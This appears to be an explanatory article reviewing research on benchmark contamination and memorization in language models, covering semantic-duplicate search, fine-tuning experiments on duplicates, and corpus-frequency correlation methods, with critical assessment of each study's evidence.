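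*Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) examines whether blocking exact copies would stop a model from revealing its training text. The study often comes up in discussions of benchmark matching, although it was about privacy and compared models' outputs, not test questions, with training text.

Researchers built a filter that stopped a model from completing any 10-gram on a list of sequences that appeared repeatedly in its training data. The model often produced a close copy anyway, with a different spelling, punctuation mark or synonym. They also found that text can pass an exact filter when its style has changed, even if its content comes from the training data.

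To measure this, they distinguished verbatim memorization, where the output repeats the training text exactly, from approximate memorization, where it comes close. They gave each model the start of a training passage and compared its continuation with the real one using BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words two texts share on a scale from 0 to 1. A score above 0.75 counted as approximate memorization. With no filter in place, up to twice as many passages counted as memorized under this definition as under exact matching.

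Ippolito and colleagues chose 0.75 by looking at examples, and they warn that it can both overcount and undercount. If a model rewrites the train problem as "A train travels 120 km in 1.5 hours; what is its velocity?", it scores about 0.67 against the original under standard BLEU, ignoring punctuation, so it wouldn't count as memorized even though the problem is the same. If the model changes only the last word of the original and asks for the train's "length", the score is about 0.90, so it would count as memorized even though it is a different question that nobody could answer.

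The study shows why the lack of an exact match for a model's solution isn't enough to conclude that the model came up with it independently. It didn't measure how often models solve benchmark questions from memory.

A model may have practised for a benchmark even when a search finds no copy of the test question in its training data. OpenAI added problems from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, another mathematics benchmark, to GPT-4's training data, and used its substring check to verify that GSM8K's test questions weren't there. Even if that check missed nothing, GPT-4 had practised on problems written for the same benchmark. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* therefore recommends treating GPT-4's GSM8K score as falling between performance on an unfamiliar task and the result of training for that test.

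## Searching for the same problem in other words

Searching by meaning can match the train problem to "How fast must a train go to get 120 km down the line in an hour and a half?", which requires the same division but is worded differently. A program turns every text into a list of numbers and finds the training texts whose numbers are closest to the test question's. A language model then checks whether any of these few candidates poses the same problem.

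### Closeness in meaning

The list of numbers is an embedding, or vector. It comes from an embedding model, which developers train to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. To compare two vectors a and b, the program usually calculates their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the vectors number by number and adding the results, and |a| is the length of a. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

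Real vectors contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the train problem gets the vector (3, 4), the cyclist problem (4, 3) and a soup recipe (4, −3). All three have length 5. The train and cyclist problems have a similarity of (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96, while the train problem and the recipe have a similarity of (12 − 12) / 25 = 0.

Two texts can have very similar vectors without posing the same problem, because the vectors also reflect topic, style and format. A question about the price of a 120 km train journey could easily be closer to the train problem than the cyclist question is.

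*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* showed that no single similarity cut-off works for all 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. A cut-off of 0.8 could work for abstract algebra but would miss reworded sociology questions, while 0.4 would produce many false alarms in algebra. The researchers therefore had GPT-4 read the closest training texts and decide whether they were reworded versions of the test question. In a 4-gigabyte sample of The Stack, they found reworded versions of 31 of the 164 programming exercises in the benchmark HumanEval. They also found that a MATH test question about three-digit "multiples of 11" was a reworded version of one in the benchmark's own training set, which asked about numbers "divisible by 11".

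The judge can only assess texts that the embedding search retrieves. In the same study, one embedding model missed nearly all the test questions that the researchers had translated into Chinese.

### Searching Olmo 3's data

Spiesberger and colleagues applied this method to far more text. They sampled 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining and midtraining data, drawing from each source in proportion to its size, and used all the post-training data for Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers without a long chain of thought. They compared each test question with about 350 million texts.

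Google's Gemini 3 Flash then labelled a sample of the closest pairs. Having it label every pair would have cost too much, so the researchers trained a smaller model as a judge for each of two programming benchmarks, using about 13,000 labels per benchmark. The benchmarks were MBPP, which contains short Python exercises, and CodeForces, which contains competition problems from the site of that name.

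All 257 MBPP exercises had at least one semantic duplicate among their 100 closest matches, as did 76% to 78% of the 468 CodeForces problems, depending on the version of the paper. Hard CodeForces problems were about as likely to have a duplicate as easy ones. When the judge checked only the closest match, the shares fell to 90% for MBPP and 28% for CodeForces. Spiesberger and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound, since a deeper search or a larger sample would probably find more duplicates.

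A duplicate problem doesn't always come with a correct solution. One MBPP exercise is to compute the volume of a sphere, and the matching training text is a C function that multiplies by 4/3. C evaluates 4/3 as 1 because both numbers are integers, so the function returns three-quarters of the correct volume. Another training example restates a CodeForces game in which Alice tries to eat as many cakes as possible and Bob tries to stop her. The accompanying solution has Bob maximizing Alice's cakes. A model could learn from such examples what kind of question to expect, but copying the code would not help it.

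### How far to trust the judge

The pair labels came from a language model, so Spiesberger and colleagues labelled some pairs by hand and had Gemini judge each one ten times. On CodeForces, Gemini never accepted a pair that they had labelled unrelated or only loosely related. Its main mistake, made 30% of the time, was to reject pairs in which the training problem is a more general version of the test problem, so that solving the first also solves the second. On MBPP, it rejected 16.5% of such pairs and wrongly accepted 4.5% of the unrelated ones. The researchers conclude that these errors make their prevalence figures too low overall.

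That is less certain for the share of problems with at least one duplicate, because the judge reads 100 candidates per problem and could wrongly accept any of them. In a test, the smaller CodeForces judge missed 21 of 128 duplicates and wrongly accepted 3 of 384 non-duplicates. At that rate of false matches, a problem with no real duplicates would get at least one about 54% of the time. The researchers had a model recheck selected matches with a final prompt, which should have removed many of these errors. The figures for the single closest match are safer because the judge checks only one candidate per problem. They still show duplicates for most of MBPP, but for little more than a quarter of CodeForces.

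### What standard filters miss

When Spiesberger and colleagues tested standard decontamination filters on these duplicates, no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. They also reviewed the methods that developers disclosed for nine models, including GPT-4, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Every named technique relied on shared wording, using n-grams of length 10 to 20. Only the documentation for Gemini 2.5 mentioned a semantic check, and it didn't explain how the check worked.

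Searching by meaning is practical for a small dataset. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items, using shared wording, near-duplicate search and a semantic assessment. That makes about five million possible pairs. A pretraining corpus with billions of documents would make trillions of pairs, and an embedding model would first have to process every document.

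Some of the contamination in Olmo 3 was detectable without semantic search. ZebraLogic is a set of 1,000 logic puzzles in which the solver uses clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house and owns which pet. Spiesberger and colleagues found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of these puzzles, with solutions, in Olmo 3 Instruct's reinforcement learning data. For grids of 4 by 4 or larger, the share was at least 70%.

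The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and Spiesberger and colleagues think training on the copies is the likely reason. The timing fits, but reinforcement learning also included other tasks that could have improved the model's logic. In the previous stage, where they found no ZebraLogic duplicates, the score had risen more, from 18% to 28.4%.

### Training on duplicates

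To find out whether duplicates can raise a score, the researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on half of a benchmark, using exact copies in some runs and semantic duplicates in others, and then tested it on both halves. They did this with ZebraLogic, MBPP and 250 murder mysteries from MuSR, a benchmark whose developers generate each story from a tree of facts and deductions. The researchers had found no MuSR duplicates in Olmo 3's data, so earlier exposure was least likely to have affected the MuSR results.

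The researchers made each MuSR duplicate by generating a new story from the same reasoning tree, sometimes after changing facts that didn't affect the answer. They reworded ZebraLogic puzzles, shuffled the clues or replaced categories such as colours with others such as shapes. For MBPP, they paraphrased the exercise, had Claude Opus 4.5 write different solutions and ran the solutions to check them. Opus also wrote the chains of thought that the model trained on.

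The table gives accuracy in percent. "Seen" is the half whose copies or duplicates the model trained on, and "unseen" is the other half.

| Fine-tuning data | MuSR, seen / unseen | ZebraLogic, seen / unseen | MBPP, seen / unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 36.9 | 46.4 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 / 87.3 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 |
| Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5 / 86.0–87.9 | 28.0–39.2 / 28.4–36.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 |
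| Training texts with similar vectors | 65.3–68.6 | 22.9 | 48.8 |

On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points on both halves. It can't have done this by memorizing answers, since it never trained on the unseen mysteries or on duplicates of them. It may have learned how to work through this kind of story by imitating Opus, which scored 91.6% on the benchmark. When the researchers instead used GPT-4.1 mini, which scored 84.0%, as the teacher, the fine-tuned model reached only about 81% to 83%.

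Results differed on ZebraLogic, where exact copies raised scores by 11.5 points on the seen half and 6.5 on the unseen half, but semantic duplicates produced little or no gain. The version that combined shuffling, substitution and paraphrasing lowered the score by more than 8 points. Rewriting may have introduced errors into some puzzles, although the researchers don't establish this.

On MBPP, exact copies mostly helped with the seen exercises, as one would expect from recall. Semantic duplicates raised scores on both halves by a more moderate 7 to 9 points. The results are somewhat noisy, because the original model's scores on the two halves already differed by 6 points.

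The last row shows that training on texts that merely had similar vectors did little to raise the MuSR or MBPP scores and lowered the ZebraLogic score. A high cosine similarity therefore doesn't show that a text will help a model with the test question.

### Gains at an estimated natural rate

A model that trains on almost nothing but benchmark duplicates is in an unusual position, so Spiesberger and colleagues also tried a more realistic dose. They had sampled 100 texts at random from the 0.1% of training texts closest to each MBPP exercise, and on average 40 were duplicates. If there are none outside the closest 0.1%, the overall rate is

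0.40 × 0.001 = 0.0004,

or 4 in 10,000 for each exercise. They then took 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples and replaced 500 of them with MuSR duplicates, four for each of 125 mysteries. For comparison, they trained a clean model without the duplicates. After ten passes through the data, the models had the following accuracy in percent:

| Model | Seen: clean / with duplicates | Unseen: clean / with duplicates |
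|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7 billion weights | 52.5 / 69.4 | 51.0 / 62.4 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 60.4 / 73.6 | 59.0 / 68.9 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 62.3 / 77.6 | 63.3 / 74.7 |

The duplicates added 13 to 17 points on the seen half and 10 to 11 on the unseen half, so a small share of duplicates can have a large effect, at least in fine-tuning. The amount of repetition also mattered. After five passes, Olmo 3 had not gained significantly on either half, while Qwen3.5 had already gained more than 12 points on both.

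The case for calling this dose natural is weak, though. The rate comes from MBPP, whose simple exercises have many near-equivalents online, while the test used MuSR, for which the search found no natural duplicates. The estimate may also be too high. At 4 in 10,000, the 350 million texts would contain about 140,000 duplicates of a single MBPP exercise. Elsewhere, Spiesberger and colleagues describe tens to one hundred per exercise, though they judged only a small part of the candidates.

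The duplicates in this test were also synthetic, built from the original logic trees. Natural duplicates are usually looser matches, often with flawed solutions. These models were also trained on the duplicates repeatedly at the very end of training. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (Kocyigit and Yildirim, 2026) found that when test items are planted early in pretraining instead, the boost from them can fade almost to zero as pretraining continues.

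### How shallow is the generalization?

Spiesberger and colleagues call generalization shallow when training helps with unseen questions from the same benchmark but not with related benchmarks. They argue that training corpora, which have grown at least 10,000-fold since 2020, contain more and more benchmark-like material. Some of the recent rise in scores may therefore come from training on typical benchmark questions rather than from better general reasoning.

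To support this, they need to show that the gains stayed within each benchmark, so they tested the fine-tuned models on a related one. For MuSR they used True Detective, another set of mysteries, and the score barely moved from 28.3%, which is close to what guessing would give. A moderate improvement in reasoning about mysteries might not raise the score on a test this hard for the model, so the flat score could mean either that the gain was shallow or that it was broader but too small to show.

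MuSR has a similar problem in the natural-rate test. Each mystery has two suspects, so guessing gives 50% accuracy, and Olmo 3 started at about that level. Some of Olmo 3's gain may have come from learning how to approach the format.

For ZebraLogic, the related benchmark was ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions that has little in common with logic grids. The ARC Challenge score also stayed flat, but semantic duplicates had not improved the ZebraLogic score, so there was no gain to carry over.

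Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP did improve the model's score on a related benchmark, HumanEval, from 55.3% to 67.0%, a larger gain than on MBPP itself. Training on exact copies lowered it to 49.2%. The researchers suggest that their MBPP duplicates were varied enough and good enough to require some real generalization. They had asked for several different solutions to each exercise, with a comment above each line, so the training set resembled a short programming course.

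The experiments therefore show that duplicates can raise scores on questions the model hasn't practised. The evidence that such gains are shallow is much weaker and comes mainly from MuSR. Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, provide an independent check on how far the benefit of practice spreads within a benchmark. They fine-tuned the model Mistral on some of a benchmark's items and tested it on others. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, accuracy on the held-out items was 86.1%, against 26.9% for a model fine-tuned without any benchmark items. On MMLU the difference was much smaller, 47.5% against 40.6%, probably because MMLU questions draw on facts from many subjects, so practising some helps less with the rest.

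Spiesberger and colleagues say that benchmark gains are confounded and partly shallow, "not that they are illusory", and warn against reading their work as a debunking of language models. They also think it would be unfair to conclude that Olmo 3 is unusually contaminated, since they could examine it only because its developer published the data. Closed models may have been trained on more duplicates, because their developers use larger corpora and often rephrase existing text to make new training data.

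### When "same problem" comes to mean "same method"

How common duplicates are also depends on what counts as one. Spiesberger and colleagues had a language model sort 1,150 CodeForces pairs and 1,200 MBPP pairs by type:

| Relation between training text and test question | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
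| Same task in another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Same problem in another human language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Opposite question with the same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| More general problem that includes the test question | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

The largest group in both benchmarks consists of different problems that can be solved with the same algorithm. Three-quarters of CodeForces problems have a semantic duplicate, but most of the matching pairs are not paraphrases.

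Even the "more general problem" group contains loose matches. One MBPP exercise asks for the stretch of a string of 0s and 1s in which the 0s outnumber the 1s by the most. The judge matched it to a training problem about finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum. The exercise becomes the training problem if the solver replaces every 0 with +1 and every 1 with −1. But thinking of this replacement is arguably the hardest part of the exercise, and the training text doesn't mention it.

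*Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (2024) compared programs by how their parts fit together, ignoring the names in them. One exercise was to check whether all the items in a list are different. The method matched it to a function called "is_simple", which performs the same check on a graph. A programmer who had seen only the graph function would still have to recognize that it solves the exercise.

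In 2023, *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* described two GSM8K questions about family ages, one in the test set and one in the training set, that differ only in their names and numbers, much like the train and cyclist problems. It raised the concern that a model might memorize the solution pattern, but left open whether such a pair should count as contamination.

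Some researchers now define contamination much more broadly. Chai and colleagues include training on one random part of a benchmark and testing on another, the traditional test of whether a model can generalize. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) proposes asking whether a model has met "semantically neighboring information sufficient to point toward the correct answer". By that standard, even the teaching page on speed could count as contamination.

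A broad definition of a match is reasonable for someone who wants to know how a model would do on unfamiliar problems, but it is much less useful for explaining how the model got its answer. If every text that teaches the method counts as a match, a model that recalled the solution and a model that learned the method and applied it will both have matches in their training data. Counting only close restatements, paraphrases and translations would keep about 27% of the CodeForces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs. For most of the others, the model would still have to recognize that a familiar algorithm solves the newly described problem, and many people would call that reasoning.

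## Correlating training-data counts with model answers

Once a corpus is searchable, researchers can count the matches for each question and check whether the model does better on questions with more matches. They can do this even if the test question itself never appears in the data. A match might be a number, a phrase, or a document that states the answer, and the choice of what to count largely determines what a correlation can explain.

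### Arithmetic with common and rare numbers

In 2022, *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* examined whether models are better at arithmetic with common numbers than with rare ones. The researchers argued that a model that has learned to multiply should do about as well on "24 times X" as on "23 times X". They gave 5,000 multiplication problems and 5,000 addition problems to GPT-J-6B, a model with 6 billion weights that EleutherAI trained on the Pile. In each problem, the first number was below 100 and the second was between 1 and 50.

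For each first number, they counted its occurrences in the Pile and calculated the model's average accuracy on all the problems that began with it. They then calculated a performance gap:

Δ = accuracy for the most frequent 10% − accuracy for the least frequent 10%.

They also calculated the gap for pairs of numbers, such as 23 and 414 (the answer to 23 × 18), by counting how often the two occurred within five words of each other. In two further tasks they replaced the operation with "#", so the model had to infer from worked examples whether to add or multiply. Accuracy is in percent and the gaps are in percentage points:

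| Task | Worked examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Gap by first number | Gap by first number and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9 | 77.6 | 89.9 |
| Addition | 2 | 88.2 | 16.8 | 21.9 |
| Multiplication with "#" | 16 | 11.0 | 39.6 | 42.6 |
| Addition with "#" | 16 | 26.2 | 38.5 | 49.9 |

A gap of 89.9 points means the model solved at least 89.9% of the problems in the most frequent group and at most 10.1% in the least frequent group. But even the "rare" numbers occurred millions of times in the Pile, so the model had seen all of them often.

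These results weaken OpenAI's argument about GPT-3's arithmetic. OpenAI had searched the training data for complete sums and found very few, but here the frequency of a single number was enough to predict much of the model's success.

Round numbers such as 10, 20 and 50 are common in text, but they are also easier to multiply, so the gap doesn't show that the model was recalling answers. Even people who know how to multiply make fewer mistakes with 20 × 14 than with 23 × 14. The researchers make no causal claim and say they may not have eliminated every confounder.

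The model's conversions of decades into years fit this explanation. With two worked examples, accuracy differed by 38.8 points between numbers that often occurred near the word "decade" and numbers that rarely did. With eight examples, the model got 99.6% right and the gap disappeared. The task only requires adding a zero, and the model was apparently applying a rule that worked for both common and rare numbers.

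Other conversions gave less stable results because each task had only about 100 questions, or about ten per group. When the number of examples for converting weeks into days rose from 8 to 16, accuracy stayed at about 28%, but the gap fell from 70.6 to 22.1 points.

### Pairing phrases from the question and the answer

In arithmetic questions, single numbers are the obvious terms to count, but most other questions have no obvious term. Wang and colleagues developed a more general method, which pairs a phrase from the question with a related phrase from the answer. They presented it at a workshop in 2024 and published a revised version at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference.

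In Wang and colleagues' example, a model translates a German sentence as "Tomorrow I will fly to the conference in Canada". A search for the whole German sentence and its translation finds nothing in the training data. But many documents contain both "Morgen" and "Tomorrow", and the researchers can count these documents.

They split the question and the reference answer into n-grams and turn each n-gram into an embedding. A question n-gram and an answer n-gram form a pair if their cosine similarity is high enough. For English trivia, the cut-off was 0.75 for 3-grams and 0.65 for 5-grams. Pairs that never occur together in the corpus drop out. For each remaining pair, they estimate the probability of the answer phrase s_y given the question phrase s_x:

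P(s_y | s_x) = C(s_x, s_y) / C(s_x)

Here C(s_x) is the number of times the question phrase occurs in the corpus, and C(s_x, s_y) is the number of times both phrases occur in the same document, however far apart. If "Morgen" occurs 1,000 times and shares a document with "Tomorrow" 50 times, the estimate is 0.05.

The researchers then look up the probability the model gives the same answer phrase, given the full question. They calculate the Spearman correlation between the corpus and model probabilities, which measures how closely the two rankings of the answers match, and call it distributional memorization. Comparing the complete distributions would take too much computation because it would require a probability for every possible phrase.

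Here is an example with invented numbers for the correct answers to five questions:

| Answer | Corpus probability (rank) | Model probability (rank) | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 (1) | 0.30 (1) | 0 |
| B | 0.10 (2) | 0.12 (3) | 1 |
| C | 0.05 (3) | 0.15 (2) | 1 |
| D | 0.02 (4) | 0.03 (4) | 0 |
| E | 0.01 (5) | 0.01 (5) | 0 |

With five answers and squared differences that add up to 2, the correlation is

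ρ = 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × (5² − 1)) = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

The correlation depends only on the order of the counts and the order of the model probabilities. If every model probability were ten times smaller, the correlation would still be 0.9, although the model would rarely produce any of these answers. A high correlation therefore doesn't mean that the model answers correctly or that it repeats a passage from its training data. "Memorization" has a much weaker meaning here than in the tests of verbatim copying.

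### Results by task and model size

Wang and colleagues applied the method to some Olmo models and to Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights. For Pythia, they used counts from the Pile. Their four tasks were MMLU, GSM8K, the translation test WMT, and TriviaQA, which asks factual questions such as which European country was the first to abolish capital punishment.

On all four tasks, performance generally rose with the number of matching pairs in the corpus. In the workshop version, this was true only of models with more than about 400 million weights. Smaller models performed close to chance on translation and trivia regardless of how many pairs the corpus contained.

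The correlations between corpus and model probabilities differed much more between tasks:

| Task | Distributional memorization | Change as models get larger |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Above 0.35 for 3-grams, below 0.25 for 5-grams | Rises |
| MMLU, knowledge subjects | Above 0.25 for 3-grams | Falls |
| MMLU, reasoning subjects | Strongest for 5-grams | Falls |
| WMT | Not significant | More new phrase pairs in the translations |
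| GSM8K | Not significant | Corpus and model rankings agree less |

The paper reports the TriviaQA result inconsistently. It first gives a value above 0.35 for 3-grams and below 0.25 for 5-grams, but the next paragraph attributes the value above 0.35 to 5-grams. The second statement is probably a slip, because the paper goes on to argue that short phrases matter more for factual questions and describes the 3-gram result for MMLU's knowledge subjects as similar to TriviaQA's.

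A correlation of 0.35 is also fairly modest. Its square is about 0.12, so the corpus ranking accounts for roughly 12% of the variation in the model's ranking. Many other things evidently affect how likely a model is to answer a trivia question correctly.

For comparison, the researchers tried a method based on infini-gram. It finds the longest run of words just before the answer that also occurs in the corpus, then counts what follows it there. On TriviaQA and MMLU, this method never correlated more strongly with the model's answers than the phrase pairs did. For factual questions, whether the corpus links a topic with an answer seems to matter more than whether it contains the exact wording before the answer.

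For WMT, the researchers counted phrase pairs in the models' translations that never occur together in the training data. Larger models produced more of them, which the researchers take as a sign of generalization, perhaps from skills that transfer between languages. But this is a raw count rather than a share, and a weak model's garbled translations contain few valid phrase pairs of any kind, so some increase is likely simply because larger models translate better. The researchers also mention an earlier study in which larger models produced fewer new n-grams, but its prompts came from text similar to the training data, which may have encouraged the models to repeat it.

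The trend with model size depends on how the researchers measured similarity. The workshop version used a linear regression on raw pair counts, while the conference version used a rank correlation. In the regression, the match between model and corpus on TriviaQA first weakened as models grew and then recovered slightly. The workshop version concluded that small models memorize while large ones generalize. In the conference version, memorization on TriviaQA rose with model size. For translation, the regression gave a similar dip and recovery, but the rank correlations were not significant. Both versions used Pythia models and the Pile, so the change in method is the most likely reason for the different results.

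### The influence check

Frequency counts can't show whether the matching documents helped the model, so Wang and colleagues also estimated the influence of individual documents. For each test example, they retrieved 50 random documents containing both phrases of a pair and another 50 containing only the answer phrase.

They then compared two gradients. One shows how to change the weights to make the answer phrase more likely in the training document. The other shows how to change them to make the same phrase more likely as an answer to the test question. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the document should also help with the question. The estimated influence is the sum of their dot products over several checkpoints:

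influence = Σ (document gradient × test gradient, at each checkpoint).

If a test example contains several pairs, the sum runs over those as well.

On TriviaQA, MMLU and WMT, documents with both phrases had more influence than documents with only the answer phrase. The difference was smallest for WMT, where the correlation had not been significant. In larger models, the documents had less influence for MMLU and WMT and slightly more for TriviaQA. The correlations for MMLU and TriviaQA followed the same trends, which is some evidence that the counts reflect documents that affected the models.

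However, the comparison is narrow. Every document contained the answer phrase, and the calculation considered only how well the model predicts that phrase. A document that also contains the question phrase provides a more similar context, so a higher score is unsurprising. The comparison doesn't include documents that contain neither phrase but teach the method, such as the page on dividing distance by time. It also leaves out GSM8K, the task for which the claim about reasoning most needs support. The result is also an estimate, since nobody retrained a model without the documents.

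### The prompt-rewriting test

Wang and colleagues suggest that if factual questions depend on memorization and reasoning questions on generalization, then prompts that resemble the training data should help with factual questions and hurt with reasoning questions. They had GPT-4o repeatedly rewrite the instruction that comes before each question to make its 3-grams as common or as rare in the corpus as possible. After each attempt, they gave GPT-4o the average number of times those 3-grams occur in the corpus.

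The table shows accuracy in percent, first with the common wording and then with the rare wording:

| Model | TriviaQA, common / rare | GSM8K, common / rare |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 6.9 billion weights | 17 / 9 | 2.6 / 2.8 |
| Pythia-Instruct, 6.9 billion | 23.5 / 23.2 | 6.3 / 7.3 |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 28.7 / 23.2 | 2.7 / 2.8 |
| Olmo, 7 billion | 36.4 / 29.8 | 2.5 / 3.1 |
| Olmo-Instruct, 7 billion | 29 / 10 | 6.3 / 7.9 |

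All ten comparisons go in the predicted direction, but the GSM8K differences are tiny. The test set has about 1,300 questions, so 0.2 points is about three questions, and even the largest difference, 1.6 points, is about 21. Differences of this size could easily be noise. Each model family was also tested with only one common and one rare instruction per task, so any quirk of one prompt would affect every model in the family.

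The TriviaQA differences are mostly larger, but word frequency may not be the cause. For Olmo, the common wording was "a single word or concise phrase" and the rare wording was "a clear and specific word or brief phrase". Olmo-Instruct scored 19 points lower with the rare wording, and it seems unlikely that having seen it less often caused the drop. "Clear and specific" may have led the model to write longer answers, which a strict scoring rule would reject.

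### Does reasoning rest on generalization?

Wang and colleagues conclude that models memorize more on simple factual tasks and generalize more on harder reasoning tasks. They use the sentence "The color of the sky is the same as the ocean" to explain why a weak correlation could indicate generalization. Statements that the sky is blue and that the ocean is blue are common, so a model that combines them could give "ocean" a high probability even though the corpus almost never continues the sentence that way. This inference would make the model's probabilities differ from the corpus counts.

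But a model's probabilities can also differ from the counts because the model cannot answer the question. This is a serious problem on GSM8K, where Li and colleagues put the Pythia models' accuracy below 5% and no model in the prompt-rewriting test reached 8%. Because Pythia got so few answers right, Wang and colleagues measured its performance by how similar its written steps were to the reference solution. A model can score quite well on this measure by producing text that looks like a worked solution but contains the wrong numbers. They did plot accuracy for Olmo, and it also rose with the counts.

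The measure of generalization on GSM8K has the same weakness. Since the Spearman correlation was not significant, the researchers used the normalized Kendall tau distance, which is the share of answer pairs that are in opposite orders in the corpus and model rankings. In the invented example above, only one of the ten pairs, B and C, is in a different order, so the distance is 0.1. Two unrelated rankings would give about 0.5. A rising distance only means the rankings agree less. By this measure, a model that assigned probabilities at random would appear to generalize better than one whose ranking followed the corpus and was also right.

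The lack of a correlation could also mean that the researchers counted the wrong text. Suppose the solution to the train problem contains "120 / 1.5 = 80", and the method pairs this with "120 km in 1.5 hours". The cyclist problem contains neither phrase, because its numbers are different. A developer could add a thousand such problems to the corpus without changing the count for this pair, though they would probably help the model a lot. The same is true of the teaching page. If the model learned from texts like these, its probabilities would probably correlate only weakly with the counts.

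The researchers also had less data for choosing the MMLU and GSM8K pairs. They found the TriviaQA and WMT pairs in large separate training sets, including about 20 million translated sentences from the European Parliament. For MMLU and GSM8K, they used the test questions themselves. MMLU has hardly any training data, and they say they lacked time to use separate data for GSM8K, which they added while responding to reviewers.

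MMLU provides a better comparison, because the same models answered both kinds of questions in the same format. The knowledge subjects showed more memorization than the reasoning subjects for 3-grams, but the two groups had similar levels for 5-grams. The grouping is also debatable. The researchers put logical fallacies and high-school microeconomics under knowledge, and college biology and professional law under reasoning. Formal logic, another MMLU subject, appears on neither list.

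Finally, some of the test questions may have been in the models' training data. Wang and colleagues checked for this only by searching for long shared n-grams, which would miss most semantic duplicates.

The finding about factual questions holds up best. When a corpus often mentions an answer together with the topic of a question, Pythia models tend to assign that answer a higher probability, and on TriviaQA this tendency grows with model size. On GSM8K, the frequency of particular phrase pairs doesn't predict how likely these models are to write the correct solution. The paper claims more than this result supports. The result counts against the simple explanation that models solve math problems by repeating common combinations of phrases, but it doesn't show that they solve them by reasoning, since they fail most of the problems.

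### Counting for each token in a chain of thought

Li and colleagues studied the 13-billion-parameter Olmo 2 Instruct model, which solved 82% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K when it wrote out its steps. Their method, STIM (August 2025), calculates correlations for individual tokens, so they could check each part of a solution for memorization separately.

At each position, STIM takes the 20 tokens that the model considers most likely. It then calculates three Spearman correlations between their probabilities and their frequencies in the corpus:

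- The local score uses how often each candidate follows the words immediately before it, as in the "pitanga" example.
- The long-range score uses how often each candidate occurs together with the five tokens in the question that most influence the model's choice.
- The mid-range score does the same with five influential tokens from the part of the answer that the model has already written.

The token's overall memorization score is the highest of the three scores, and the source with that score counts as the dominant one. For example, the model converted the binary number 10010110 into 180 instead of 150. Li and colleagues attribute this error mainly to long-range memorization, because "180" occurs relatively often in the corpus with several of the symbols in the question.

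They tested four tasks: GSM8K problems, the bare formulas from those problems, counting fruits in a list, and capitalizing book titles. They also made an unusual version of each, using larger numbers, decimals or binary for mathematics. One conversion multiplied a number by a prime and added another prime, so that 5 might become 13 × 5 + 17 = 82. For titles, they asked the model to capitalize the first letter of the last word.

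| Task | Accuracy with steps, usual / unusual version | Accuracy without steps, usual / unusual version |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K problems | 82.0 / 25.6 | Not reported |
| Formulas | 89.8 / 39.3 | 33.3 / 11.3 |
| Counting | 43.1 / 19.2 | 40.5 / 21.4 |
| Capitalization | 26.7 / 53.1 | 87.5 / 47.8 |

Li and colleagues see the drops as a sign that the model relies on familiar patterns. This is plausible, but multiplying 82 is harder than multiplying 5 even for someone who doesn't rely on patterns. The capitalization result is stronger evidence. The model capitalized 87.5% of ordinary titles correctly when it answered directly, but only 26.7% when it worked through them step by step. It had probably memorized many of these titles as they appear on book covers, and recalling them worked better than following the rule.

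To compare memorization in correct and incorrect reasoning, the researchers took up to 200 correct and 200 incorrect answers for each version of each task. They used a second model to pick out the first faulty step in each incorrect answer and the step it rated lowest in each correct answer.

Correct steps had higher memorization scores than incorrect ones in the usual versions, but lower scores in the unusual versions. Common patterns seem to help when a problem resembles the training data and to lead to errors when it doesn't. A high score alone therefore doesn't show whether the model is right.

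Scores were also higher for the mathematics tasks than for counting and capitalization, whereas Wang and colleagues found less memorization in tasks that need more reasoning. The two studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues compared probabilities across questions to see whether the model assigns higher probability to answers that the corpus links to the topic. Li and colleagues compared 20 possible tokens at one point in one solution. If the model has written "distance divided", then "by" is both the most common next word and the right one. Its high local score mostly shows that the model has learned common English phrasing. A solution can consist largely of such phrases and still apply them to a new problem.

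The scores also need a baseline, because the overall score is the highest of three correlations, each based on only 20 tokens. If all three were independent and there were no real relationship, the highest would still average about 0.19. This doesn't explain why some tasks score higher than others, but it means a small positive score is no evidence of memorization.

Li and colleagues tested whether memorization scores can locate errors. They used GPT-4o to mark the wrong tokens in each faulty step, then compared these with the tokens that had the highest scores. In GSM8K problems, the top-scoring token was one of the wrong ones 45.5% of the time, compared with 15.8% for a randomly chosen token. Over all four tasks, the figures were 31.2% and 14.2%.

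The scores therefore contain information about where the model goes wrong, but random choice is easy to beat. Numbers are probably more likely than ordinary words to be wrong in a calculation, so a method that always picked a number might also do well.

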